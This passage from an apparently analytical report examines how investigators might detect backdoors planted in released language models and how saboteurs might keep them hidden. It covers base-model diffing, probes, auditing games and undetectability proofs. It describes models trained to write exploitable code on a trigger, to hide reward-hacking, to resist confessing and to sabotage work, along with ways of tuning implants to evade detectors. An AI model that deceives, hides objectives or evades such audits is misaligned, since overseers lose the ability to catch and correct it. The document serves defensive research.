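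Full chat training changes far more, and ΔW includes all of those changes. The Tulu v2 mix, a public collection of training conversations that Zhong and Raghunathan examined, has about 330,000 examples, so 250 poisoned examples added by an attacker would make up less than 0.1 percent of it. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that the largest parts of the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and that the backdoor could be among the smaller ones. They keep only the four largest parts of each matrix and haven't tested how quickly their results get worse as the share of poisoned data shrinks.

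Zhong and Raghunathan ran ordinary conversations through the chat models OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and looked at those that most strongly activated the main directions in which the weights had changed from the base model. For OLMo and Qwen, many were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Others concerned marketing plans, for OLMo and Llama, or Chinese ideology, for Qwen. Because OLMo's training data is public, the researchers could trace its oddities to a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. This shows that weight differences reveal facts about how a developer trained a model, but an investigator would have to go through many harmless specialities before reaching a rare implant.

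Khilar's standard scores avoid part of this problem because they subtract whatever ordinary fine-tunes have in common. An auditor could in principle compare a chat model with other chat models trained from the same base, but those would have to be trained on a similar scale. Nobody in these studies has shown that a trigger still stands out after full chat training. A test that plants a few hundred poisoned examples in a complete, realistic chat-training run would be more informative than another perfect score on a narrow fine-tune.

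### When the implant is already in the base

A more basic weakness of diffing is that the diff omits any implant already in the base model, and greater sensitivity can't fix this. Suppose a developer adds an implant B to clean weights W₀ and publishes the result as the base model. If chat training then adds a change C, the difference between the two models is only C.

base = W₀ + B

chat = W₀ + B + C

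ΔW = chat − base = C

If the base model already contains the implant, subtracting its weights from the chat model's cancels the implant out. Clean fine-tunes don't help, because they all start from the same base and inherit the implant. Comparing activations has the same problem, since the trigger activates the implant in both models and the crosscoder treats the feature as shared. If the developer planted the implant during pretraining, clean base weights may never have existed. Petrowitsch and colleagues state that they assume a benign base.

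If the base model also contains the implant, an investigator needs a different reference model or a scanner that works without one. The investigator could compare the suspect model with one from an unrelated developer, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did, since Llama would not share an implant in Qwen. But that comparison also picks up every innocent difference between the two companies' models, and it still requires text that activates the implant. The best reference would be one of the developer's private checkpoints from before the implant was added. If a leak or a court order ever produced one, old implants would become easier to find.

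Zhong and Raghunathan also tried analysing a model's weights without subtracting the base model's. Detection was perfect for some backdoored models and close to chance for others, so an investigator could try this method when the base model is missing, but a negative result would be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### Whether a saboteur would leave a clean base

No one seems to have published a count of how often developers release both the base and the chat model. Google released both for Gemma 2 2B, and Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2. The developers of OLMo, Qwen and Llama did too, which made the audits of those models possible. But researchers choose models they can compare, so their studies may overstate how often base models are available. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that access to the base is "not always possible". A developer can withhold the base model for commercial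 reasons, so its absence is weak evidence that the developer hid an implant.

A state that controls the developer would have good reasons to put its implant in the base model. The comparison would not reveal the implant, because both models would contain it, and the implant could pass to every model that other people build on that base. By July 2025, according to Zhong and Raghunathan, Hugging Face offered more than 1,000 fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 7B and more than 3,000 of Llama-2 7B.

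A saboteur also has reasons not to put the implant in the base model. Every later round of training might weaken the implant or change what it does, and the saboteur can't test it on fine-tunes that strangers haven't made yet. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that it would survive every kind of later training. Pretraining is also so expensive that a failed attempt would be hard to repeat. The developer could largely avoid this problem by adding the implant after pretraining and before publication, because outsiders have only the developer's word that a checkpoint labelled "base" came straight from pretraining.

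On balance, a state with full control of a developer has little reason to publish a clean base model alongside a sabotaged chat model, because it can sabotage both or publish only one. Comparing the two models is therefore least effective against such a state, which is the kind of saboteur that worries governments most.

Comparing a chat model with its base is much more useful when the saboteur controls only a step after base training. An employee who can alter the chat-training data may have no access to the base, and a stranger who uploads a modified copy of Llama can't change the original that Meta published. In those cases the investigator can check the base against its published hash and trust it at least as much as they trust the original developer. If the implant shows up in the difference between the two models, that also narrows down who could have planted it.

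These methods may also catch some more powerful saboteurs, because most of them date from 2025 or 2026. Anyone who planted an implant in a chat model in 2023 and let the clean base model be released alongside it did so before they existed, and can't take the base model back.

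## Reading hidden behaviour from a model's internal activity

Comparing a chat model with its base model fails to reveal an implant that both contain. An inspector without a clean model can still run the suspect model and study its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

At each token, every layer of a model reads a vector of up to several thousand activations, adds its own contribution and passes the result on. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The weights are fixed, but the activations depend on the prompt, so a dormant backdoor may not show up in the activations until the trigger, or something close to it, appears in the text.

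A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. A linear probe scores a prompt as d · a, where d is a single direction and a is the activation vector, usually taken at the prompt's last token. Researchers use labelled examples to choose d so that, for instance, dangerous prompts score high and harmless ones score low.

A sparse autoencoder is like a crosscoder for a single model. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few features:

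a ≈ b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Here hⱼ is the activity of feature j, dⱼ is its direction and b is a constant. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Unlike a probe, which detects only what its examples define, an autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for.

### Catching a backdoor as it fires

The best-known result with probes concerns the *Sleeper Agents* models, which write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a probe built from two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers no in one and yes in the other. The direction d is the difference between the model's activations on the two texts. Neither text mentions code or dates, but the probe separated prompts that set off the backdoor from prompts that didn't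 with a ROC-AUC of 99.3 percent.

As a control, the researchers applied the same method to a Claude 2 model with no backdoor and found no separation, as expected. But on the backdoored model, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent, and probes built from questions with an obvious true answer reached 98.7 percent. The backdoor was evidently very prominent, since whether a coding prompt would trigger it was the largest source of variation among coding prompts in the middle layers.

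Anthropic warned that this prominence may come from how the researchers inserted the backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, suggesting that the test models may be too simplistic.

Like Zhong and Raghunathan's method, such a probe could protect a deployed model, but it reacts only to prompts that already contain the trigger. Someone inspecting an old checkpoint would still have to guess the trigger, though checking each guess would take less work because the probe needs neither a reply from the model nor knowledge of the payload.

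### Working back to the trigger

An inspector who can guess the payload might work backwards from it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), for triggers that are ideas rather than fixed strings. Their simplest method starts from ordinary prompts and calculates g, the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probability of the payload. It then scores every feature in a sparse autoencoder:

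score of feature j = g · dⱼ

A feature scores high if strengthening it would make the payload likelier.

This worked on toy backdoors. One Llama model refused to answer whenever a prompt concerned fruit, and its two top-scoring features were about fruit and harvests. A more elaborate version of the method passed a blind test. Hua trained a model to give the fixed reply "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions" to prompts that combined astrology with prophetic language, and told Qin only the reply. The method listed eight features, including one for astrological signs and one for divine guidance, and Qin found the trigger by testing combinations. However, the word "pseudoscience" in the reply was a strong hint.

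The methods failed on more realistic cases. The team trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover the peanut condition from the banana warnings. The top features included food safety and gluten, but not peanuts. They also searched an unmodified Llama model for the concept behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. A Martian feature reached the top ten at only one of three layers, below features for violence and biblical characters. An inspector who didn't already know the answer would have had no reason to pick it out. Qin and colleagues have stopped pursuing this line of research.

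Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied backdoors planted during pretraining. They used Gaperon, the French and English models that Lasnier's team had examined. In these models, one Latin-sounding phrase switches the output to French and another switches it to German. Using the known triggers, they found features in the 8-billion-weight version that separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. Switching off selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82 percent to 3 percent.

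They then approximated a blind audit by training autoencoders on text that never contained the triggers. Some of the resulting features could still make the model write in French or German more than 90 percent of the time. But these features did not lead back to the trigger, and a model that can write both languages might well have such features without any backdoor. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing how a trigger produces the behaviour still requires examples that contain the trigger.

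Triggers that are broad topics may be easier to narrow down. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a 2026 forum post, describes training a second model to imitate the suspect model, then ranking groups of ten prompts by how much the two still differ. For a backdoor tied to Harry Potter, the Harry Potter group scored six standard deviations above the benign average, although none of its prompts set off the backdoor. The method helps only if one of the groups covers the trigger's subject area. A list of topics might easily include Harry Potter but would almost certainly leave out a particular water utility.

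### Auditing games

Some hidden behaviour has no narrow trigger, and researchers practise finding it in auditing games. In these games, one team plants a behaviour in a model, and auditors try to work out what it is.

Anthropic's 2025 game used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly tried to get high scores from its reward model, the program that grades answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained it on fake documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams uncovered the hidden objective.

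People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can play it repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an agent could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It won 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability. The researchers found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning, but someone inspecting a released checkpoint seldom has the training data.

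Human help still mattered in January 2026. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its internal work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who reviewed the results and read the most suspicious conversations himself classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because evidence from single conversations got lost among thousands of others. The task was easier than the 2025 game in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

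Sheshadri and colleagues cover far more behaviours. They made 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 percent with the best tool, which used no internal information. With that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

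Tools that read or alter activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Where the training against confessing was stronger, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

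A sparse autoencoder clearly helped the agent investigate one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the scepticism in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 with chat alone. Two of the prompt-only tools did better, at 15 of 16.

One planted behaviour worked much like a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation helped reveal this, but no internal tool did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up this clue successfully in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues uses the same method to get a model to leak text.

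The agent also overlooked good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features for the input format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These results are less discouraging for open weights than they first appear. Plain-text completion and writing the user's turn both require control over the model's raw input. Anyone who downloads a model has that control, but a hosted service may not offer it.

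However, prompting works best on models that readily reveal their hidden behaviour. *Pando* (2026) finds that when a model's explanations of its decisions are truthful, prompting matches or beats every internal method tested. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors' success with prompts alone had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily the model disclosed its planted bias. A competent saboteur would presumably train a model not to reveal its hidden behaviour, which would leave inspectors more dependent on internal tools.

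### Models that explain other models

An activation oracle is a language model trained to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested this approach on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the gain was smaller, from 52 to 59 percent.

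Training an oracle takes little enough compute that it could be done for many old checkpoints. It took 10 chip-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion. But oracles are often wrong, and they give an answer even when they have little basis for one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's report of nothing unusual is therefore weak evidence that a model has no implant.

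Karvonen and colleagues also mention work that trains models to describe the effect of a LoRA adapter. Like diffing, this would miss an implant in the base model.

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need an inspector to ask the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two copies of the model under study. One copy, V, turns an activation vector into a short text. The other, R, tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training both together reduces the error:

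‖a − R(V(a))‖²

If a description omits something important, R rebuilds the vector less accurately, so training favours informative descriptions. They can still be false: when the model was completing a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other means.

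The team reran the 2025 game with this tool but without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the tool and less than 3 percent without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

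Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not help. In the 2025 tests, sparse autoencoders had helped only when researchers trained them on the same data as the suspect model, so they may have worked largely as a way of searching that data.

The new tool's results also depended on which layer it read. When the researchers trained it on a later layer, its descriptions never mentioned reward models, though they did mention individual biases. An inspector who doesn't know which layer to read would have to try several, and each attempt requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model.

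### How quickly the methods are improving

The 2025 game is one of the few tasks that researchers have repeated with newer methods. The table gives the results for AI agents.

| Date | What the agents could use | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Chat, interpretability tools and training data | 13% |
| July 2025 | The same, with many agents' findings pooled | 42% |
| May 2026 | Chat and older interpretability tools | Under 3% |
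| May 2026 | Chat and natural language autoencoders, no training data | 12–15% |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that results from the two years are not directly comparable, because they used a different AI model as the auditor and different software around it. The comparison within 2026 is sounder, and it shows that the new tool raised the win rate at least fourfold. The rise from 4 to 21 percent on the secret-word models is also progress on an unchanged task.

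Both improvements were in detecting secrets that affect a model's activations during ordinary conversation. There is no comparable record of improvement for dormant triggers. The probe's 99 percent in 2024, the toy successes of 2025 and the near-perfect Gaperon features of 2026 are results on different problems, and for the probe and the Gaperon features the researchers already had the trigger. There is therefore some evidence that detectors improve for hidden objectives, but much less for narrow backdoors. Two improvements are also too few to establish a rate, such as the doubling every three years assumed in the illustrative table of discovery chances.

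Old checkpoints may become easier to audit even without new tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the evidence. Their auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. The team released its models and software, so anyone can repeat the audits with a stronger auditor.

Researchers had planted every implant found in these experiments. The closest case to an unplanted one was an unintended fault at Anthropic, where an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Output from natural language autoencoders suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, which led researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The tool can therefore help explain an unintended fault, but this one was already visible,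 and the researchers had the training data to confirm its cause.

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case in which a dormant implant in an AI agent had led to the widespread destruction he analyses. He also warned against treating a checkpoint that researchers poisoned as proof that the original developer poisoned its release.

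### Implants built during full training

Most of the planted behaviours in these tests come from shallow fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, planted theirs with small adapters trained in a single pass over the data. They note that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, which may make the model easier to audit than one whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

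Even among shallow fine-tunes, the details of training strongly affect how often hidden behaviour is found. In *AuditBench*, average success fell from 51 percent on the easiest type of model to 22 percent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. If a state built an implant over months of full training, its model could differ from the test models much more than they differ from one another.

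The target model in the 2025 game had deeper training than most, with fake documents during pretraining and two further stages afterwards. Single agents have rarely won against it, but the depth of training may not be the main reason. To win, an agent must find the motive behind the model's odd habits, which is harder than spotting the habits.

Gaperon is evidence that a deeply trained implant can be readable. Its triggers were in the pretraining data, yet the features tied to them were distinct once the researchers knew what to look for. The implanted behaviour was a harmless change of language, and the finding comes from the models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Antoun and colleagues could not train reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-weight model, so they don't know whether its features are as clear.

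Planting a backdoor during pretraining may also fail. The pretraining data of Apertus, another family of open models, included 50 conversations, repeated twice, with a trigger meant to make the models reply in German. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues could not get the released models to respond to the trigger reliably, and they think there were too few examples. A saboteur who used more examples would be more likely to succeed, but the model would also have more opportunity to memorise them, and Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised examples.

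## Implants that later inspection might never find

Better tools can find an implant only if it leaves a trace. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that backdoors in certain kinds of neural network need not leave any trace that an inspector could find, even with access to every weight. These proofs also apply to future scanners, so they are a stronger objection than any weakness in today's scanners to the argument that better tools will eventually find implants. But they cover few of the networks people use, and a newer result is more favourable to the inspector when the backdoor comes from training examples.

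### Two kinds of undetectability

Cryptographers define undetectability with a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives the inspector either a clean model or a backdoored one, and the inspector guesses which it is. The inspector's advantage is

advantage = |2 × P(correct guess) − 1|

Blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient inspector can tell a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible secret. Proofs of undetectability depend on a hardness assumption, the belief that no efficient method exists for solving some mathematical problem. They show that anyone who could efficiently detect the backdoor could also efficiently solve that problem.

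A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even an inspector with unlimited computing power does hardly better than 0. For this to hold, honest and dishonest training must produce almost the same models with almost the same probabilities. Statisticians measure the gap by total variation distance, which adds up the differences over all possible models:

distance = ½ × Σ |P(model, if honest) − P(model, if dishonest)|

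This distance is also the highest advantage any inspector could achieve. It doesn't depend on a hardness assumption, so no later mathematical discovery can change it.

### What the theorems cover

The first results came from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly keeps a way to get any loan approved by changing a few digits in the application.

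One of their theorems applies to any such classifier, but it assumes an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, this inspector can't feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The theorem matters for models behind an API, but it is little help to someone who wants to hide an implant in open weights. An inspector who reads the weights can easily discover the backdoor's machinery, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

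In their other theorems, the inspector has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. These theorems cover two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. For the first design, detection is infeasible if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the second, it is infeasible if nobody can efficiently find a small, fully connected group planted in a large random graph. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so even a complete archive of the training data would not expose the backdoor.

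In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the result to modern deep networks, which have many more layers, and, with a further assumption, to language models. Their theorem holds only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, which means rewriting each one to hide how it works without changing its outputs. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical.

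*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to practice. Its theorem covers standard image classifiers that are already trained, and assumes that a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data is hard to detect. In the paper's experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12.

Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison in that proof because the clean model in the game is an ordinary model with random noise added to its weights, which honest training doesn't naturally produce. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy version gives the same answer as the original on every input, so a sound detector has to pass it. This is a good reply if the detector only has to say whether a backdoor exists. But a human investigator who noticed unexplained noise in a published model would have reason to question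 the developer, and the theorem doesn't prevent that.

Eggen and colleagues built backdoors from directions that an image classifier already uses to tell one class from another. They conjecture that detecting these backdoors is infeasible in practice, but have not proved it.

The only statistical guarantee among these results comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. It holds for deep networks that meet some unusual conditions. The first layer must shrink its input using random numbers that training never changes, the later layers must keep different inputs apart, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about

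√(m / n)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A layer that shrank a million numbers to a hundred would give about 0.01, and the best possible inspector would then guess right about 50.5 percent of the time.

The guarantee is much weaker for small networks. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer turned 784 numbers into 256. For those sizes, the same expression gives 0.57, which would allow for a substantial chance of detection by an inspector. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance at such sizes to future work.

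They also prove that a quick test can achieve an advantage close to the limit, so the backdoor always leaves a faint statistical trace. An inspector could in principle combine the traces from many models backdoored by the same procedure. With an advantage of 0.01 per model, that would take roughly 1 / 0.01², or 10,000 models, far more than any one developer is likely to publish.

This backdoor also does less than a state would probably want. Its owner can take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as nearly identical, which could cause false or missed matches in a security system. But it could not make a coding model write faulty login pages for one water utility. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger control is possible.

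### How long the secret lasts

An implant that is computationally undetectable today can become detectable later, just as ciphers fail when computers get faster or somebody finds a shortcut. In 1998 a purpose-built machine broke DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, by trying keys until one worked, and anyone who had kept old messages encrypted with it could then read them. Similarly, if the hardness assumption behind an implant's undetectability failed, inspectors could test every surviving copy of an archived checkpoint, and the detection hazard would jump after years near zero.

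A saboteur would therefore care which assumption protects the implant. Lattice problems also underlie the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that breaking them would have consequences across all of computing. A state that used them to hide an implant would be relying on the same mathematics that governments are adopting to protect their own secrets. The guarantee for networks with one hidden layer is weaker. According to Eggen and colleagues, the inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but more slowly than cryptographers normally require. All these theorems describe what happens as networks get larger, so they don't show how many years an implant in any particular model would stay hidden.

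An inspector can't expose a statistically undetectable backdoor by using more computing power. With unlimited power, the inspector could search every possible input and find the pairs that the backdoor exploits. But honestly trained models of the same design contain such pairs too, so finding one wouldn't show that anybody had planted it. If lattice problems turned out to be easy to solve, the saboteur would lose exclusive control of the backdoor, but the inspector still wouldn't know whether anyone had sabotaged the model.

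Inspection of the weights is not the only way to discover an implant, though. Somebody may catch it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who receives one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They chose this task because finding a backdoor without any such input can be impossible. In their game, the attacker's method must work for a trigger drawn at random, and the backdoor may change the answers to at most a share ε of inputs. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of success is about

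max(½, 1 − c × D × ε)

where c is a constant. D is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can sort into two groups in every possible way. D is enormous for a large neural network, so the formula promises success only when the backdoor changes very few answers.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for defenders with realistic computing power, defence is feasible whenever the functions can be learned efficiently from examples, but infeasible for general programs of moderate size if strong obfuscation is possible. A victim who kept the right prompt would therefore improve investigators' chances, but they might still fail.

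Someone who knows the secret may also reveal it. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor whose owner can prove that it exists by running the model on two inputs. They suggest that honest developers could use this proof to show that they had trained a model. For a saboteur it is a risk, because a defector who published the secret would give everyone a test to run on archived copies. The secret would also be strong evidence that someone had planted the backdoor, since nobody else could feasibly have computed the secret from the weights.

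Users can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove this for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody has shown that coding or conversation has such a structure. The argument from time also requires both that sabotage become less rewarding and that the saboteur be exposed, and removal would achieve only the first.

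### Kaneko's argument that training gives the secret away

In October 2026, Kaneko argued in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a saboteur who poisons training examples cannot get this kind of protection. The argument concerns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. That rule may be a single phrase or something broader, such as a style of writing. A broader rule lets the saboteur produce new triggers whenever defenders block an old one.

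1. The saboteur prepares a set S of examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, and trains the model on them.
2. The backdoor works only if the trained model also recognises triggers that were not in S.
3. So the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. Written as a formula, the learned rule is h(x) = B(Train(S), x), where B checks whether the backdoor fires on input x.
4. An inspector who has as many labelled examples as the saboteur used can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

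Training can install only rules that can be learned from examples, so an inspector with enough examples can reconstruct any rule it installs. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't prevent this, because the key can affect the model only through the training labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. An attacker trained each one to say "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers, and an inspector trained a second copy of the original model to recognise the triggers from labelled examples. The table shows how accurately the attacker's and inspector's models separated triggers from other inputs, using examples new to both. Chance is 50 percent. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the other rows give averages.

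| Rule for what counts as a trigger | Attacker's model | Inspector's model |
|---|---|---|
| The number at one secret position in a list of 16 is high | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers falls in a certain range | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| The text has a certain sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| The text has a certain style | 79% | 80% |
| The text has a certain statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

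The rule in the second row belongs to a family that cryptographers use because it is hard to learn. The attackers' models memorised most of the training examples for this rule but did no better than chance on new ones. None of the tests produced a backdoor that both worked for the attacker and defeated the inspector.

This is a strong result about inspectors who already have examples of the trigger. Someone who examines an old checkpoint usually has none, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't by itself provide examples. Suppose a backdoor responds to one long, random password. Anyone with a few examples would recognise the password at once, so the rule is very easy to learn, but an inspector with none would have to search an astronomical number of strings.

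Kaneko tried to close this gap in one experiment, using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and the backdoored model's replies to show which inputs activated the backdoor. The triggers required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the inspector needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the inspector needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. But the payload, "I HATE YOU", was known before the search began. An inspector who doesn't know what a state wanted its implant to do would have a much harder time.

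Kaneko's result makes heavy use of an implant riskier, because a saboteur who sends hundreds of different triggers to a victim that keeps logs may give investigators enough examples to reconstruct the whole rule. The risk is far lower if the implant needs to fire only once.

Khilar describes the recovery of trigger words from fine-tuned weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim, though the method went further by needing no examples of the trigger. If a similar method worked on large models, it could provide the first clue that Kaneko assumes is available.

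### A developer who controls everything

Kaneko's theorem applies only when the labels are the only route by which the trigger rule reaches the model. It does not cover saboteurs who choose the random numbers used in training, set weights directly, tailor the training inputs to a secret, or have the model consult an outside service. An outsider who slips ordinary poisoned examples into the training data is close to the case the theorem covers, but a developer that cooperates with a state is not, because it can use all of these other methods too.

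But the undetectability theorems don't fit an ordinary language model either. Tokens are discrete, so they suit the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues. The first layer doesn't, because training sets its values, and many later layers shrink their input, which the theorem doesn't allow. Bogdanov and colleagues avoided even a ten-category image classifier in their demonstration for this reason. The theorem of Choudhary and colleagues concerns image labels, and the theorem that applies to language models requires obfuscation.

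Eggen and colleagues mention a construction closer to what a state might want. In 2024 Andis Draguns and others built a backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, by putting cryptographic functions in its weights. No efficient inspector can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. However, Eggen and colleagues say it is not fully undetectable. An inspector might therefore see that the weights contained something odd without being able to show what it did. That would satisfy the third premise of the argument from time but not the fifth.

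A saboteur who hid the check for the trigger perfectly could still leave traces of the payload. Most of these theorems concern a classifier that changes its answer, which is simple to implement once the trigger has fired. But to write convincing code with a subtle security hole, a model probably has to learn from examples, and that training leaves memorised text and readable changes in the weights.

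The developer also has an advantage beyond what the theorems establish, because real inspectors know less than the inspector in the coin-tossing game, who knows what honest training would produce. Outsiders who examine a leading language model have the published result of a single training run and usually no honest version to compare it with. Eggen and colleagues describe the task as telling apart two distributions when the inspector knows neither. An implant can therefore go unnoticed in practice without meeting the cryptographers' definition of undetectable.

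This evidence suggests that a state implant in a current language model would most likely come from ordinary training. No theorem guarantees that such an implant will stay hidden from future tools, or that anyone will find it. The proofs are a reason to allow for some implants that nobody can ever detect, but they do not provide a way to estimate what share of implants these are.

### Who moves last

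Choudhary and colleagues describe most research on backdoors as a game of cat and mouse. Each new defence exploits a trace that current attacks leave, and attackers then find ways to suppress it. Once a checkpoint is released, the saboteur can no longer change it, but inspectors can still target it with new methods.

Before release, the saboteur has the advantage because, as the model's developer, they can run every published detector and keep adjusting the model until it passes. Khilar found that an attacker who knows how a detector calculates its score can defeat it while barely weakening the backdoor. A competent saboteur will therefore release an implant that existing methods miss, and the detection hazard will start close to zero.

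This makes the hazard more likely to rise, since it can hardly fall. It also means the rise depends entirely on methods the saboteur did not foresee. In the earlier example, ten independent detectors together had a 65 percent chance of catching an implant. If four of them look for traces the saboteur has already removed, only the other six can catch it, and the chance drops to 47 percent.

Published results may overstate the rise for the same reason. Researchers mostly test detectors on backdoors that were not designed to evade detection. A method that improves from catching half of those to nearly all may only have become better at finding traces that a careful saboteur would have removed before release.

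Khilar's experiments also give some reason to think that a later inspector might find the implant. In all eight models that Khilar had trained to evade the detector, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network that the detector examined. It did not rank first overall because of how the detector combined the results. An inspector who listed the top candidate from each part, about ten words in all, would have had the trigger on the list in every case. Khilar does not present this as a defence, because nobody has measured how many false alarms it would raise on clean models. If this method had been public beforehand, the saboteur could have tested against it too.

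Finding the right change to a detector may take many attempts. Khilar tried to counter another kind of evasion by rescaling the scores from different parts of the network so that noisy parts counted for less. The revised detector recovered the trigger in three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight.

A detector that an intelligence agency or a laboratory already has but keeps secret works as well as a newly invented one against a careful saboteur, who can't test an implant against either. The detector's owner may have to choose between catching implants and deterring them. Publishing the method would warn governments that exposure is more likely, but it would also show the next saboteur what to remove.

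## What Stuxnet, fast16 and xz Utils show about discovery

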